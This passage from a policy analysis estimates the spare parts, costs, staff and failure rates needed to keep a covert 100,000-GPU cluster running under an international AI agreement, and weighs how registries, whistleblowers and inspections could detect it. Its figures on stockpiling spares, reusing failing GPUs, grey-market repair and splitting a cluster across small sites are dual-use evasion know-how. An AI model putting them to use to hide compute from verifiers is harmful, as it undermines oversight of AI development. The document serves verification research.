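| Server memory modules | 80 | 2,200 | 6,500 | 180 |
| Solid-state drives | 120 | 460 | 1,250 | 40 |
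| Transceiver modules | 500 | 2,000 | 9,600 | 170 |
| Cables | 50 | 200 | 1,400 | 17 |
| Network cards | 20 | 360 | 1,350 | 30 |
| Power supplies | 120 | 750 | 1,500 | 60 |
| Fans, pumps and other cooling parts | 30 | 625 | 1,250 | 50 |
| All parts, rounded | 1,900 | 9,600 | 31,900 | 800 |

The low and middle figures for drives come from Meta's interruption counts. Drives stopped the Llama 3 run three times, which scales to about 120 failures a year in the reference cluster. The 30 drive interruptions in the 32,000-GPU run scale to about 460 a year. Salpekar and colleagues attribute a growing number of those interruptions to a firmware bug that left drives in a read-only mode, so an update might have saved some of the drives. But interruption counts miss drives that fail without stopping the job. The high case assumes that operators replace 1% of drives a year.

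There is even less evidence for power supplies and cooling, because a server can often keep running when one power supply or fan fails. The low cases count only the failures that stopped a job at Meta. The middle cases assume that operators replace 1% of power supplies and one cooling part for every 20 servers each year, and the high cases double both rates. These rates are guesses, and a liquid-cooled cluster might need more pumps, valves and seals.

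The cluster would use more parts when it was new. Lablup recorded GPU hardware failures on new B200s at a rate of 17% a year. At that rate, the reference cluster would need about 1,400 replacement GPUs a month if each failure meant a new module.

### Pallets and truckloads

To convert parts into freight, we assume that a boxed GPU module with its heat sink takes up 15 litres, a power supply or cooling part 6 litres, a network card 3 litres, a cable 2 litres, a drive 1 litre, and a memory module or transceiver 0.3 litres. We also assume that a loaded pallet holds 1.5 cubic metres and a large truck carries 26 pallets.

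| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume per year (cubic metres) | 16 | 56 | 164 |
| Pallets per year | 11 | 38 | 110 |
| Pallets per month | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Truckloads per year | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

GPU modules make up 80% of the volume in the middle case, so the result depends mostly on the size of their boxes. If every box were twice as large, the middle case would still need only about three truckloads a year. The original 12,500 servers would fill about 480 trucks if each server took up one pallet.

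The volume of parts would rise sharply if the operator replaced whole assemblies, as IBM's vendor sometimes did after a GPU board failed. If one in ten GPU replacements required a new server, shipped on its own pallet, the operator would need another 300 pallets a year in the middle case, or about 12 truckloads.

### A site with 500,000 H100-equivalents

A site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have a little under half the computing power of Colossus 2. If built from H100s, it would have 62,500 servers and use five times as many replacement parts as the reference cluster. Network parts would scale the same way, because three layers of 128-port switches can connect up to 524,288 GPUs.

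The site would need fewer machines if it used newer chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures H100-equivalents by the speed of 8-bit arithmetic, and its chip counts imply that one B200 equals about 2.5 H100s. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* gives almost the same ratio in 16-bit arithmetic for the GPUs in a GB200 rack, which are also Blackwell chips. At that ratio, the site would need 200,000 Blackwell GPUs, in either 25,000 eight-GPU servers or about 2,800 NVL72 racks.

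The table applies the middle replacement rates to eight-GPU servers of both generations.

| | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs installed | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Servers | 62,500 | 25,000 |
| GPU modules replaced per year | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| All parts replaced per year | 48,000 | 19,000 |
| Pallets per year | 190 | 75 |
| Truckloads per year | 7 | 3 |

The 60% reduction is a fairly safe estimate for network parts. The B200 servers that Lablup studied each have eight 400-gigabit ports for traffic between GPUs, the same number as Nvidia's H100 server, so a cluster with fewer servers needs fewer transceivers and cables.

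A site with 200,000 B200s may not need far fewer replacement GPUs than one with 500,000 H100s, because it would have almost as much HBM. Each B200 has 192 gigabytes, so the site would have about 38 million gigabytes, compared with 40 million at the H100 site. HBM caused 72% of the interruptions from GPU faults in the 32,000-GPU run, excluding PCIe errors. If HBM replacements are proportional to the amount of memory and other GPU replacements to the number of GPUs, the B200 site would replace about 12,000 GPUs a year, only a fifth fewer than the H100 site.

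Rack-scale systems also contain parts that ordinary servers lack. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that the copper backplane joining the GPUs in a GB200 rack was not very reliable even after long testing, and that operators lacked good tools for diagnosing it. It was published in August 2025, before anyone had completed a large training run on these racks, so the parts may have improved since. An operator would still want spare backplane parts and switch trays, which the table leaves out.

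### Regular deliveries and an initial stock

With regular deliveries, the operator needs only a small stock on site. If the cluster uses an average of 250 replacement GPUs a month and failures are independent, a stock of 287 would be enough in 99% of months. However, new GPUs have to keep arriving for as long as the cluster runs, including after an agreement takes effect.

Buying all the spare GPUs at the start removes that dependence but requires a forecast of how many will be needed. At the middle failure rate, the cluster would use 9,000 over three years, or 9% of the number installed. If that rate is correct, a stock of about 9,200 would be enough 99% of the time, so random variation adds little. Uncertainty about the rate matters far more, because at the high rate a stock of 9,000 would last one year.

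Patel and Nishball put the price of an H100 server at about $190,000 for a large cloud company, or $250,000 with its share of networking, storage and other items. The reference cluster would therefore cost about $3.1 billion, excluding the building. Dividing the $190,000 server price by eight gives $23,750 per GPU. This assigns the server's whole cost to its GPUs, so it should also cover the stock of memory, drives and other server parts. The estimate below adds a share of the network and storage cost equal to the share of transceivers in the stock.

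| Stock for three years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU modules | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 |
| All parts | 5,800 | 28,800 | 95,600 |
| Pallets | 33 | 113 | 329 |
| Cost | $80 million | $230 million | $700 million |
| Share of the original purchase | 2.5% | 7% | 22% |

The middle stock would cover about 140 square metres of floor with its pallets unstacked, or 0.2% of the reference cluster's estimated floor area. A covert buyer might pay much more than these prices, since Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. That would raise the cost of both the cluster and the stock, so the cost percentages would change little.

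The stock could also consist of complete servers. The same 9,000 GPUs come in 1,125 servers, which would cost about $210 million. These would also contain 36,000 memory modules and 11,250 drives, far more than three years of repairs would use. The servers would fill about 43 trucks instead of four or five, in addition to the 480 trucks for the main cluster.

At the middle rate, the site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 45,000 replacement H100s or 18,000 replacement Blackwell GPUs over three years. The Blackwell GPUs would cost about $780 million at Patel and Nishball's price of $3.1 million per GB200 rack. The complete site would cost about $10.8 billion at their all-in price of $3.9 million per rack, so the replacements would again cost about 7% of the total.

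All these estimates assume a constant replacement rate. The published records are too short to rule out a sharp rise in failures in the third year, which would make the stock run out early.

### Running without replacements

If a fraction f of GPUs dies each year, independently of one another, the share of n-GPU machines that still have every GPU working after t years is

(1 − f)^(nt)

At 5% a year, 0.95^8 = 66% of eight-GPU servers would be intact after one year, but only 0.95^72 = 2.5% of 72-GPU racks.

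| GPUs lost per year | 1% | 3% | 5% | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs working after one year | 99% | 97% | 95% | 91% |
| Eight-GPU servers intact after one year | 92% | 78% | 66% | 47% |
| 72-GPU racks intact after one year | 48% | 11% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| GPUs working after three years | 97% | 91% | 86% | 75% |
| Eight-GPU servers intact after three years | 79% | 48% | 29% | 10% |
| 72-GPU racks intact after three years | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

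Counting only intact servers greatly overstates the loss of computing power, because most GPUs in a damaged server still work. If 5% of the reference cluster's GPUs failed in a year, about 4,200 servers would have at least one dead GPU. By moving working GPU modules between servers, technicians could keep 11,875 servers complete and give up only 625. This would require no new GPUs, but it could take up to 5,000 module swaps, so it would save little labour compared with ordinary repair.

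Racks are harder to rebuild because their GPUs are mounted four to a tray. If 5% of GPUs failed each year, 81% of trays would be intact after one year. If a job needed only 16 of a rack's 18 trays, as in Reflection AI's arrangement, about 32% of racks could still run it without changes. If technicians also moved good trays between racks, about 92% could.

When failures concentrate in a few servers, more of the others stay intact. The ten GPU failures that Lablup could match to a server occurred on seven of its 63 servers, whereas random failures would have affected about nine. If GPU failures in the reference cluster were equally concentrated, losing 5,000 GPUs would damage 3,500 servers and leave 72% intact instead of 66%. With two dead GPUs in each damaged server, 80% would be intact. Some repeated failures also come from a single bad GPU, and an operator who replaces nothing would lose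 that GPU only once.

Clustering of failures does less to keep whole racks intact. At the same rate, an average rack would lose 3.6 GPUs a year, so half the racks could stay intact only if the other half lost an average of more than seven each.

Software can also route work around failed GPUs, although the work may be hard to divide evenly among those that remain. *FailSafe* (2025), a paper on running trained models through hardware failures, gives the example of seven GPUs doing the work of eight. Some layers of a model divide evenly among seven, but attention layers consist of at most a few dozen units called heads, and each head normally goes to one GPU. With 64 heads, eight GPUs would take eight each, but among seven GPUs at least one would have to take ten. The attention work would then take 25% longer, compared with 14% if it divided evenly.

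Arfeen and colleagues simulated a training job on about 32,000 GPUs in groups of 32, assuming that repairs took five days. The job needed 90 spare groups to run without pausing if each failure removed a whole copy of the model. It needed 16 if damaged groups could continue with less work, and none if the racks could also give surviving GPUs up to 30% more power. These results cover only temporary losses of up to about 0.4% of GPUs. A cluster that lost 5% of its GPUs a year and replaced none would exceed that level within a month.

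The simulated groups could keep working with as few as 28 of their 32 GPUs. If GPUs failed independently at a rate of 5% a year, 98% of groups would still have at least 28 working after one year, but only about half would after three. Rerouting could therefore replace repairs for about a year, after which technicians would have to regroup the surviving GPUs.

An operator short of replacements could also keep GPUs with damaged memory in service. Kim and colleagues built software that uses redundant data in the server's ordinary memory to reconstruct the contents lost in an HBM error, then resumes training on the same GPU. They tested recovery from individual faults on up to 72 A100s, so it is unclear how long a GPU with worsening memory would remain useful.

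The table compares the three supply patterns for the reference cluster over three years at the middle rates.

| | Regular deliveries | Stock bought at the start | No replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs delivered with the original hardware as spares | Few | 9,000 | 0 |
| GPUs delivered later | About 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Pallets per year after the start | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of parts, as a share of the original purchase | 7% | 7% | 0% |
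| GPUs working after three years | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Average computing power over three years | 100% | 100% | Up to 96% |

The 96% figure holds only if technicians keep regrouping the working GPUs. Even at a high failure rate of 9% a year, the average would be 87%. Cutting off the supply of parts would therefore slow a covert cluster gradually rather than stop it quickly, unless failures increased sharply with age.

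### Project Natick

Microsoft ran a data center without repairs for two years. In Project Natick, it sealed servers in a steel container filled with dry nitrogen and lowered it 117 feet to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands in 2018. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of the 855 submerged servers failed in just over 25 months, compared with eight of 135 similar servers on land. Microsoft puts the number submerged at 864 and the failure rate at one-eighth of that on land.

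That ratio is based on only 14 failures, so the true ratio could be from about 3 to 25. The project team suspected that fewer servers failed because nitrogen causes less corrosion than oxygen and nobody was present to bump the equipment. Microsoft also cited the steady temperature outside the container. The test changed all of these conditions together, so it can't show how much each one helped.

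Microsoft's plan for such data centers resembles the no-replacement case. Operators would switch off the few servers that failed and replace the whole set about every five years. At Natick's failure rate, 98% of the servers would still be working by then. If 3% of GPUs failed permanently each year, only 30% of eight-GPU servers would still have all their GPUs working after five years.

Natick is a weak guide to GPU clusters because its hardware was so different. According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead*, its 12 racks held 864 servers with programmable accelerator chips, or 72 per rack. A rack of 72 H100 servers would draw more than 700 kilowatts. Sealing out oxygen and people would not obviously prevent HBM faults, the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU run, and it would stop technicians from reseating loose modules and cleaning fibre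 connectors.

Even Natick's servers on land were far more reliable than GPU servers. At their rate, the reference cluster would lose about one server a day, compared with eight crashes a day at IBM's average rate for A100 servers. Dividing a GPU failure rate by eight because a cluster is sealed would apply a result from one kind of machine to another with different weak points.

Microsoft has ended Project Natick and says it is not building undersea data centers, but HiCloud, a Chinese company, has continued the idea. Knapp's *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* (2026) reports that HiCloud's new data center has 2,000 servers, and China Money Network's *China's First Wind-Powered Underwater Datacenter Revolutionizes Energy Efficiency* (2026) gives a capacity of 24 MW for the site off Shanghai. That would allow 12 kilowatts per server, slightly more than an H100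 server uses. If the site does run GPUs, its failure record would be much better evidence than Natick's.

### Repairing GPUs without the manufacturer

A cluster can also reuse its own broken GPUs if someone can repair them. Around a dozen small companies in China repair advanced Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export there, according to the Reuters report *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China. One company in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, and another says it can repair up to 200.

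Together, the two companies could repair 700 GPUs a month, which is nearly three times the 250 that the reference cluster would replace in the middle case and slightly below the 750 in the high case. The H100 site with 500,000 GPUs would replace 1,250 a month in the middle case, 550 more than the two companies could repair. The other ten or so companies might cover the difference if each could repair 55 a month.

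Cost wouldn't be an obstacle to repairing GPUs. The larger company charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and the smaller one charges about 10% of the original price. Repairing 3,000 GPUs a year would cost about $4 million to $8 million, while buying 3,000 new ones at $23,750 each would cost $71 million.

The type of fault limits repairs more than the companies' capacity does. The companies offer software testing, fan repair, circuit board and memory repair, and replacement of broken parts, but Reuters gives no success rate. Nor does it establish whether they can replace HBM inside an H100 package, which is much harder than replacing a separate memory chip on a gaming card. If HBM accounted for 72% of dead GPUs and repair companies could fix only the others, they would return about 830 of the 3,000 GPUs each year, and the operator would need about 2,170 from elsewhere.

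These companies also serve other owners, so a covert cluster couldn't count on the whole trade's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 466,000 chips to China by the end of 2025. The report's industry sources say that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, the reference cluster would need 1,700 to 4,200 repairs a month. Even the lower figure is more than double the capacity of the two companies. But people in the repair trade mostly see broken chips, and their estimate includes repairs as minor as a new fan.

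Later reporting adds detail about methods but little about volume. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes Chinese repair shops that salvage valuable chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs, so two modules with different faults could sometimes yield one that works. Haslam (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*, reports that newer rack-scale hardware has also reached China. Repairing it without Nvidia's help would probably be harder, since even authorised operators struggled to diagnose faults in the backplanes.

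The existing trade could plausibly extend the life of a 100,000-GPU cluster, but there isn't enough evidence that it could keep one at full capacity without some new GPUs. An AI agreement might also restrict the repair companies. The larger company has a test room for 256 servers, which would hold 2,048 GPUs if each server had eight H100s. That is 128 times the registration threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

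### The parts that would be hardest to replace

GPU modules would be the hardest parts to obtain under an agreement that tracked new AI chips. In the middle case, they make up about 31% of the parts that the reference cluster replaces, but most of the cost. A replacement must fit the same board and work with the same software, so a state that secretly made its own chips couldn't use them to repair H100 servers and would have to build whole servers around them.

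The boards and switch chips that connect GPUs inside a server or rack would come next. They are specific to Nvidia's systems and have little use elsewhere, so an operator would have to buy spares in advance or take them from other machines. These parts might go untracked unless the agreement listed them separately from the GPUs.

Fast network cards and transceivers should be easier to get, because ordinary cloud data centers use them too. Server memory, drives, power supplies and fans have the widest range of uses and would be the easiest to replace. Custom cooling parts for GPU modules are less common, but a capable machine shop could probably make many of them.

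## Whether staff and spare parts could give a covert cluster away

Other states could learn about a covert cluster from the replacement GPUs it needs and the technicians who install them. The technicians know where the cluster is and can describe the inside of the building. A shipment of parts helps outsiders only if they already know where such parts ought to go.

### What verification proposals say about people and supplies

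*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six approaches that could each verify compliance if fully developed. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The paper's list of people who might know about an undeclared cluster includes maintenance workers, guards, suppliers of chips and energy, and finance, procurement and legal staff.

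Maintenance staff may be a minority of the people who know about a covert cluster. Published papers credit 287 people with work on GPT-4, 529 on Llama 3 and 1,254 on Gemini, and these lists probably leave out data center staff. The reference cluster would have about 150 permanent staff. Such staff could make up a larger share as AI takes over more of the research, because people may still have to build and maintain the data centers.

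The same paper ranks information from data center suppliers lower, as one of 15 supplementary methods that it describes as too narrow or too easy to circumvent to verify compliance alone. AI chips are the exception. Inspectors could check the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from the factory until the chips are destroyed.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests searching customs data for a surge in GPU imports that far exceeds the needs of declared sites. Banks could also flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. Both methods are better suited to detecting the original purchase than upkeep. The reference cluster would cost about $3.1 billion to equip, while its 3,000 replacement GPUs a year would cost about $71 million, spread over many small orders.

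Experts disagree about how likely staff are to expose a covert cluster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective" and note their strong precedent. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, see "severe limitations" when the stakes are high, because a state could keep witnesses away from inspectors or employ only people it trusts.

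Most of the precedents come from company law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three of them exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement. A bank can't select and watch its employees as closely as a state's security service can, so the objection from Harack and colleagues is stronger for a covert cluster than for a bank. It applies less to outside suppliers and vendor engineers, whom the state may not have chosen.

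Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because, they argue, the chip supply chain is narrow and easy to monitor, while hidden sites may be hard to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also focuses on chips. Its coalition of states would locate existing chips through supply chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers, then track new ones from production onward.

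### How large a covert project might be

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group estimated, with 80% confidence, that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that China begins a competent effort a year before the agreement, and that the United States carries out its side well but gets no unambiguous evidence of the violation.

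The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, though one branch of the scenario uses about 500,000. If the percentages apply to the scenario's world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The reference cluster has 100,000, half the low end of that range.

The median does not account for detection after the project has started, which is when maintenance would produce evidence. The group thinks other states would very likely detect a project of this size eventually, but is less sure they would without new technology such as better lie detectors.

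A larger project using B200s would need about 6,000 to 12,000 replacement GPUs a year if it had 500,000 H100-equivalents, and 18,000 to 36,000 if it had 1.5 million. Projects of these sizes would have about 430 and 1,300 permanent staff, assuming Colossus 2's computing power per megawatt and one worker per megawatt. The staff numbers could be lower, because very large sites tend to need fewer people per megawatt.

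A covert cluster would also need upkeep for years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) assumes that 1.5% of computing power stays hidden, just above the top of the group's range. It reports the group's calculation that a covert project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) and gain a decisive advantage.

The share of GPUs that would still work after a decade is uncertain. If 3% failed permanently each year and the operator replaced none, 74% would survive ten years. At 9% a year, 39% would. Both figures assume that the failure rate doesn't rise with age, and the A100 record from the Delta supercomputer covers only 895 days, about a quarter of the ten years. A project that had to run for ten years would therefore depend on replacements much more than one that could finish in two or three.

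### The chance that someone talks

Suppose that N people work at a covert site for T years, and that each has a probability p of giving other states a credible report in any one year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

The exponent is the number of person-years, so doubling the staff has the same effect as doubling the time. The table uses the low case of 35 staff and the central estimate of 150. The values of p are assumptions, since no one has measured this rate well for secret state projects.

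| Chance of a report per person per year | 35 people, 3 years | 35 people, 10 years | 150 people, 3 years | 150 people, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 4% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 36% | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 65% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The argument that years of maintenance must eventually expose a covert cluster holds if p is 1 in 100, and is still fairly strong at 1 in 1,000 with a full commercial staff of 150. At 1 in 10,000, that staff would probably keep the secret for a decade. An analyst who knows the exact headcount therefore still can't estimate the chance of a leak well without narrowing down p.

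Staff turnover makes a leak more likely, because people who leave still know about the site. If a fifth of the 150 staff left each year and were replaced, 300 former staff would know about it after ten years. If they were as likely to report it as current staff, including them would double the person-years to 3,000. At a 1 in 1,000 chance per person per year, the chance of a report would rise from 78% to 95%.

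The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. The same security service would screen and watch everyone at the site, so if its methods worked on one person, they would probably work on most others. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 19 in 10,000 for the whole staff. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a report from 150 people in ten years falls from 78% to 54%. Uncertainty about a shared rate always lowers the result, because a very high rate can't raise the chance above 100%.

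People could also influence one another. A successful escape abroad might encourage colleagues to follow, while a harsh punishment might silence them.

The formula also treats everyone as equally well informed, but a technician may know that a building holds thousands of GPUs without knowing that the state has failed to declare it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a partial remedy, in which employees privately check their employer's declarations or share information that should match them. An employee who believed a site was lawful could then reveal a violation unintentionally. This works only if other states can reach the employee, however. The paper proposes that states regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifying side controls, and a state would be very unlikely to send staff from a site whose existence it denied.

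Construction adds many more possible informants than upkeep does. At the peak, about 1,200 people might build the reference cluster. If that many worked for a full year, they would put in as many person-years as 150 operating staff would in eight years. But most builders would leave before the GPUs arrived, and might know only that they had built a large industrial building with an unusual amount of power and cooling.

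### When replacement GPUs leave a trace

Outsiders would struggle to detect the reference cluster's demand for replacement GPUs from sales figures alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Replacing 3% of these a year would take 45,000 to 60,000 modules, and a covert cluster that needed another 3,000 would raise that total by only 5% to 7%. Because the plausible replacement rate runs from 1% to 9%, outsiders could not tell whether the extra sales were unusual.

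Records of individual chips would be far more useful. Harack and colleagues describe a registry that gives each AI chip a unique identifier and lists its current owner. The identifier could be a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. If the registry needed only occasional updates, inspectors could instead photograph a patch of glitter glued to each chip, since the pattern would be hard to copy.

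Repairs change which chips are in a server, so the registry would need to be updated to match. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors recheck small portions of a data center's hardware after the owner does maintenance. If owners also had to hand in dead GPUs for destruction, they would normally return one for each replacement. An owner who kept requesting replacements without returning the old GPUs would need to explain where they were.

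Clerical errors would limit what such a registry could show. If it covered two million GPUs and one record in every thousand was wrong, it would list 2,000 GPUs with the wrong location or owner. With that many errors, the reference cluster's 3,000 unmatched purchases a year would not be overwhelming evidence, though they would be much more suspicious if they all came from one buyer than if they were scattered among hundreds of owners.

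A registry that could detect 3,000 missing GPUs a year should also detect the 100,000 in the original cluster, unless the state had acquired them before the records began. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the diversion starts a year before the agreement. In that case, replacement purchases would give other states a second chance to detect the cluster. But an operator that had already bought enough spares would not need replacements, so the absence of suspicious purchases is weak evidence that no covert cluster exists.

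Purchases of memory modules, drives and transceivers are less informative, because many lawful buyers need them. An order for the boards or switch chips that connect GPUs would be suspicious if the buyer had declared no machines that use them.

### Telling a covert cluster from lawful ones

A covert cluster's upkeep is too small and ordinary for most outsiders to notice. In the middle case, the reference cluster receives about three pallets of parts a month and employs no more people than a medium-sized factory. An observer who saw the pallets and the night shift would learn only that the building was probably a data center.

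The likelihood ratio expresses how much a piece of evidence should change an observer's mind. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the site is covert, divided by the probability of seeing it if the site is lawful. The update rule, from Bayes' theorem, is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If 90% of covert clusters and 90% of lawful data centers receive regular deliveries of server parts, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing deliveries at a site doesn't change the odds that it is covert. If investigators would find some other evidence at half of covert clusters but only one in 200 lawful data centers, the ratio is 100, and finding that evidence multiplies the odds by 100.

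The table shows how likely a site is to be covert, given evidence of different strengths. The first row assumes that one site in 5,000 is covert. The second assumes that other evidence, such as satellite images, has already raised the probability to one in ten.

| Probability before | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
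| 1 in 10 | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 makes a site that was already under suspicion more likely than not to be a covert cluster, but a site chosen at random would still have only a 0.2% chance of being one. Most upkeep evidence is therefore useful for confirming a suspicion but poor at raising one. For example, if satellite images show a large undeclared building with heavy cooling equipment, deliveries of GPU modules would help rule out a chemical plant or an ordinary warehouse.

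Evidence from maintenance can raise suspicion by itself if lawful sites would rarely produce it. A technician might describe thousands of GPUs at an address missing from the declarations, or a repair shop might receive a module whose serial number belongs to a GPU that the registry lists as destroyed. The main innocent explanations are mistakes and false reports, so the strength of the evidence depends on how common those are.

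Observers can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios for several clues, because the clues aren't independent. Pallets of server parts, night-shift technicians and steady electricity demand all suggest that a site is a data center. Once an observer knows that it is, each clue adds almost nothing to the case that the site is covert.

#### False reports and follow-up

False reports can outnumber true ones even if they are rare at any one site. Suppose there are 5,000 lawful data centers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of prompting a false report in a given year, for an average of about five false reports a year. If a single covert site has 150 staff, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it that year, there is about a 14% chance of a true report. A report that arrives without further detail would then have only about a 3% chance of being true.

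A report is much more likely to be true if it contains details that investigators can check. If half of true reports contained such details but only one in a hundred false reports did, a detailed report would have a 58% chance of being true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that financial rewards could encourage false allegations, and suggests paying only when independent evidence confirms the claim.

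Even a low probability can justify a closer look, since with only five or six reports a year the parties could follow up every one. The paper's options for ambiguous evidence begin with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. Verifiers could then ask for more intrusive access or, in extreme cases, demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Switching off declared clusters would not stop a hidden one, so an inspection would be more useful for a suspected covert site.

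Harack and colleagues warn that a state could demand to inspect a site for reasons unrelated to the agreement, and that a state with a secret informant may not want to reveal what it knows for fear of exposing them. A report from a crew member might therefore convince one government long before that government could persuade others.

The absence of reports is also evidence, though usually weaker. If there was a 78% chance that at least one of 150 people would report a site within ten years, a decade without a report reduces the odds that the site exists by a factor of about 4.5. If the reporting rate is 1 in 10,000 per person per year, it reduces the odds by only about 14%. This is an example of what Harack and colleagues call the asymmetric burden of proof. A state can easily show inspectors a data center it has, but can't easily prove it has no others.

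### One large site or many small ones

MIRI's argument about technicians concerns a network of small sites that train one model together over the internet. To make such a network harder to run, MIRI has since tightened the draft treaty to also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that a violator would now need five times as many sites and nearly twice as much money to train a frontier-scale model in secret.

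The reference cluster's 100,000 H100s would fill 6,250 sites of 16 GPUs each. The table compares this arrangement with a single site, assuming the middle failure rate and four hours of travel for each repair.

| | One site | 6,250 sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per site | 100,000 | 16 |
| Server repairs per day | 20 | 20 |
| Hours per repair, including travel | 4 | 8 |
| Repair technicians | 29 | about 48 |
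| GPUs per technician | 3,400 | 2,100 |
| Other permanent staff | about 120 | No resident crew, but probably a local contact for each site |
| GPUs exposed by the discovery of one site | 100,000 | 16 |

Splitting the cluster doesn't increase the number of repairs, because the servers fail just as often. Each site would need a repair visit only about once every ten months. Travel raises the number of technicians by two-thirds, to 48, even though small sites need almost no work on optical links. Each technician would look after about 130 sites. Even with tens of thousands of sites, the traveling technicians might therefore number fewer than the full staff of one large data center.

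Small sites can't easily share spare servers. Keeping one spare at every site would take 6,250 servers, half the number in the cluster, while a single large site could manage with 31 spares if repairs took a day. But a network that could keep training after losing a site might not need local spares. If each repair took five days, including the wait for a technician, about 100 of the 12,500 servers (0.8%) would be out of use at any time.

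The local contacts would greatly increase the number of possible informants. Each site needs a room, about 23 kilowatts of power and an internet connection, so a landlord, caretaker or neighbour is likely to know that something is there. If one such person per site had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it each year, the chance of at least one report would be 46% in the first year and 85% within three years. At the same rate, the chance that at least one of the 150 people at a single large site would report it in the first year is 1.5%.

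These reports would also be much weaker evidence than a technician's account of a hall with 100,000 GPUs, because two servers in a rented room could belong to a university or a small company. MIRI's draft would allow inspections of suspected sites, and MIRI expects that inspectors might find evidence at one site that leads them to the rest, although an operator could disguise the network traffic between sites.

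As MIRI rightly says, no state could guarantee the silence of everyone who maintained such a network, but the same is true of a single large site. The network's greater weakness is that so many people would know about some part of it. A technician could also report far more than a landlord. One who revealed all 130 sites on their round would expose about 2,000 GPUs, or 2% of the total, and give inspectors 130 places to look for links to the other sites.
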